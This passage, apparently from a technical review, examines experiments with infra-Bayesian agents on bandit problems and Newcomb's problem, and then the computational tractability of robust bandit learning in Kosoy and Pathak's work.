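1. It goes through a fixed grid of candidate policies, each of which assigns a probability to every action. It computes each policy's expected reward under every stored a-measure and keeps the lowest.
2. It selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest, and draws an action from it.
3. When it sees the outcome, it applies the infra-Bayesian update rule to every stored a-measure.

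The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it can't create new corners, and the list never grows.

With a single a-measure, the infra-Bayesian agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian one. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits, giving both agents the same hypotheses and random seeds. The two agents made exactly the same choices and had exactly the same regret.

### Two arms with known limits

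In the first experiment, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism sets both probabilities anew on every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2.

Each baseline is a Bayesian agent certain of one corner of the allowed region. Only one of the four corners, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, favours arm 1, so an agent certain of that corner always pulls arm 1. The table compares the two choices, measuring regret against the better arm in the true environment.

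| Policy | Lowest expected reward per turn | Highest regret per turn | Environment with the highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.8 |
| Always arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.4 |

Over 1,000 turns, the worst-case regret is therefore 300 for the infra-Bayesian agent and 500 for the Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues plot the possible range for each agent and one simulated run in that agent's worst environment.

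This result depends largely on the choice of baseline. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed region expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it also pulls arm 2, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that an infra-Bayesian can choose an arm from the intervals alone, while a Bayesian also needs a prior. The infra-Bayesian agent is also designed to maximise its worst-case reward, so a good worst case mainly confirms that the code works.

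The agent doesn't learn in this experiment. It would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 had given higher rewards for a long time. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. Never switching is optimal under this law, but an agent can also switch safely. In the long run, Exp3 would also average at least about 0.4 per turn, and it would move to arm 1 if that arm kept giving higher rewards. The experiment has no such baseline.

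Aryal and colleagues list as a limitation that their agent's regret grows linearly with the number of turns. The regret in the table does grow this way. But always pulling arm 2 has no regret from the first turn when regret is measured against the law's guarantee of 0.4, so this experiment can't test whether infra-Bayesian regret vanishes over time.

### The price of caution

The agent has something to learn in a further experiment, which Aryal and colleagues call a trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The published results fit a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 turns. On those figures, a pull of the trapped arm is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average. (This isn't a trap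 in the learning-theoretic sense, because the agent can always switch to the other arm.)

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives a reward more often, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. Each Bayesian agent assigns a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 to the world being risky. Some are greedy and always choose the arm with the highest expected reward, while others use Thompson sampling. The next table gives each agent's total regret relative to someone who knows the true world.

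| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4.5% | 9.6 | 125.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 64.5% | 624.0 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 8.0% | 38.4 | 115.2 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 580.8 | 950.4 |
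| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 7.6 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does no better than a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, but far better than one that assigns the true situation a probability of only 1%. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for the risky case, but its hypotheses must include that case. If its designers had left the case out, it would have pulled the trapped arm too.

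When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gives it more regret than the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 means that it typically pulled that arm on 99 turns out of 100. Averages are a fairer comparison than medians, which can miss rare disasters. In a risky world, an agent that pulls the trapped arm until the first catastrophe has an average regret of about 610. Risky worlds make up 1% of the total, so they add only about 6 to the Bayesian agent's average regret, which remains far below the infra-Bayesian agent's. By the same arithmetic, always avoiding the higher-reward arm has the lower average regret once more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

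### Newcomb's problem

In the coded version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

P = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent's expected reward is 10P + (1 − p), because it gets the $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing and the extra $1 whenever it takes both boxes. The expected reward increases with p if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below 0.55.

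| Accuracy α | Expected reward, one box | Expected reward, both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, and it earned the rewards that the formula predicts. The agent can't beat this predictor by tossing a coin, because the prediction depends on the agent's probability of one-boxing. For example, at α = 1, one-boxing half the time earns $5.50. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in other problems with predictors, including some where the best policy is random.

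The agent knows the payoffs, the accuracy and the formula from the start, so it has nothing to learn and never updates. Murphy has no choices, because the formula fixes the probability of each prediction, so the program doesn't need the Nirvana trick. Any planner that compared whole policies using the same formula would make the same choices. The experiment confirms that the program can represent outcomes that depend on its policy. It doesn't test whether an agent could discover such a dependence from experience, and the comparison with causal decision theory is an argument rather than a simulation.

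The experiments have no states and don't measure how infra-Bayesian regret changes as the discount rate approaches one, so they don't test the learnability theorems. A more relevant test would give an agent a prior over several laws, such as the broad and narrow laws for arms A and B, and check whether its regret under each law shrinks as its lifespan grows.

### Why larger agents are expensive

The program is fast because its problems are small. A grid of policies with probabilities in steps of 0.1 has 11 members for two arms but 92,378 for ten. When earlier observations matter, a policy needs an action for every history. Two actions and two observations give about two billion deterministic policies over five turns. Bayesian planners also face this growth in the number of policies.

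The sets can also take a lot of memory to store. Each basic measure in the program gives an arm a fixed reward probability. If Murphy can instead choose either end of an interval after every history, five pulls of one arm involve 31 binary choices, and the set of distributions has 2³¹ corners, again about two billion. Updating is also harder because there are more unseen branches to account for.

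For a single infra-MDP, the agent can work out the worst case one turn at a time instead of listing the corners. This shortcut doesn't extend directly to a prior over many laws, because the best action then depends on the current weight of every law and on the reward already secured under each. Storing the prior as one set doesn't solve the problem, because ten laws with four a-measures each can produce 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. The program can store the laws separately and add up their worst cases for any given policy, but it still has to search for the best policy.

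### Finding the best arm

Even without states, finding the best worst case can be infeasible when there are infinitely many arms. Kosoy set computational cost aside when analyzing IUCB in 2024, and Appel and Kosoy didn't address it in 2025. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case that a learner can handle in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size and the number of turns T. In this case, the arms form a ball in several dimensions, the possible average outcomes form another ball, and the reward is linear in both. As in Kosoy's earlier work, each hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome.

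Their learner maintains an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arm and average outcome it has seen. It gives each arm x the score

min over y of [ r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y) ],

where r is the reward and p measures how far the outcome y is from what the ellipsoid covers. The penalty λ makes the learner optimistic, because an unfamiliar bad outcome lowers an arm's score only if it is bad enough to outweigh the penalty. The learner plays the arm with the highest score until the average outcome becomes too unfamiliar, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. This happens only about log T times. Each choice adds at most about λ to the regret, and each turn adds about 1/λ, so the total is of order λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ to √T gives a regret of order √T, apart from logarithms.

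Computing the score of one arm is easy, but comparing all the arms is hard because there are so many. In ten dimensions, a grid with ten points per dimension would contain ten billion arms. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, so the search becomes a single maximisation with a few quadratic constraints. An algorithm published by Daniel Bienstock in 2016 can solve this problem to any required accuracy in polynomial time.

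Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Examples include replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for the probabilities of finitely many observations, and letting the arms form an arbitrary polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis.

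The difficulty comes from the number of corners the polytope can have. An arm's worst-case reward is a convex function of its position, so some corner is always among the best arms. But a cube in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, even though it has only 60 faces. A simplex has only one more corner than it has dimensions, so if the arms form a simplex, the agent can run Exp3 on the corners. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class in which planning is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

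Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra improved their original T^(2/3) bound to √T and that language models drafted the detailed proofs from their notes. They leave open whether their techniques extend to the setting of Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, which includes episodic infra-MDPs.
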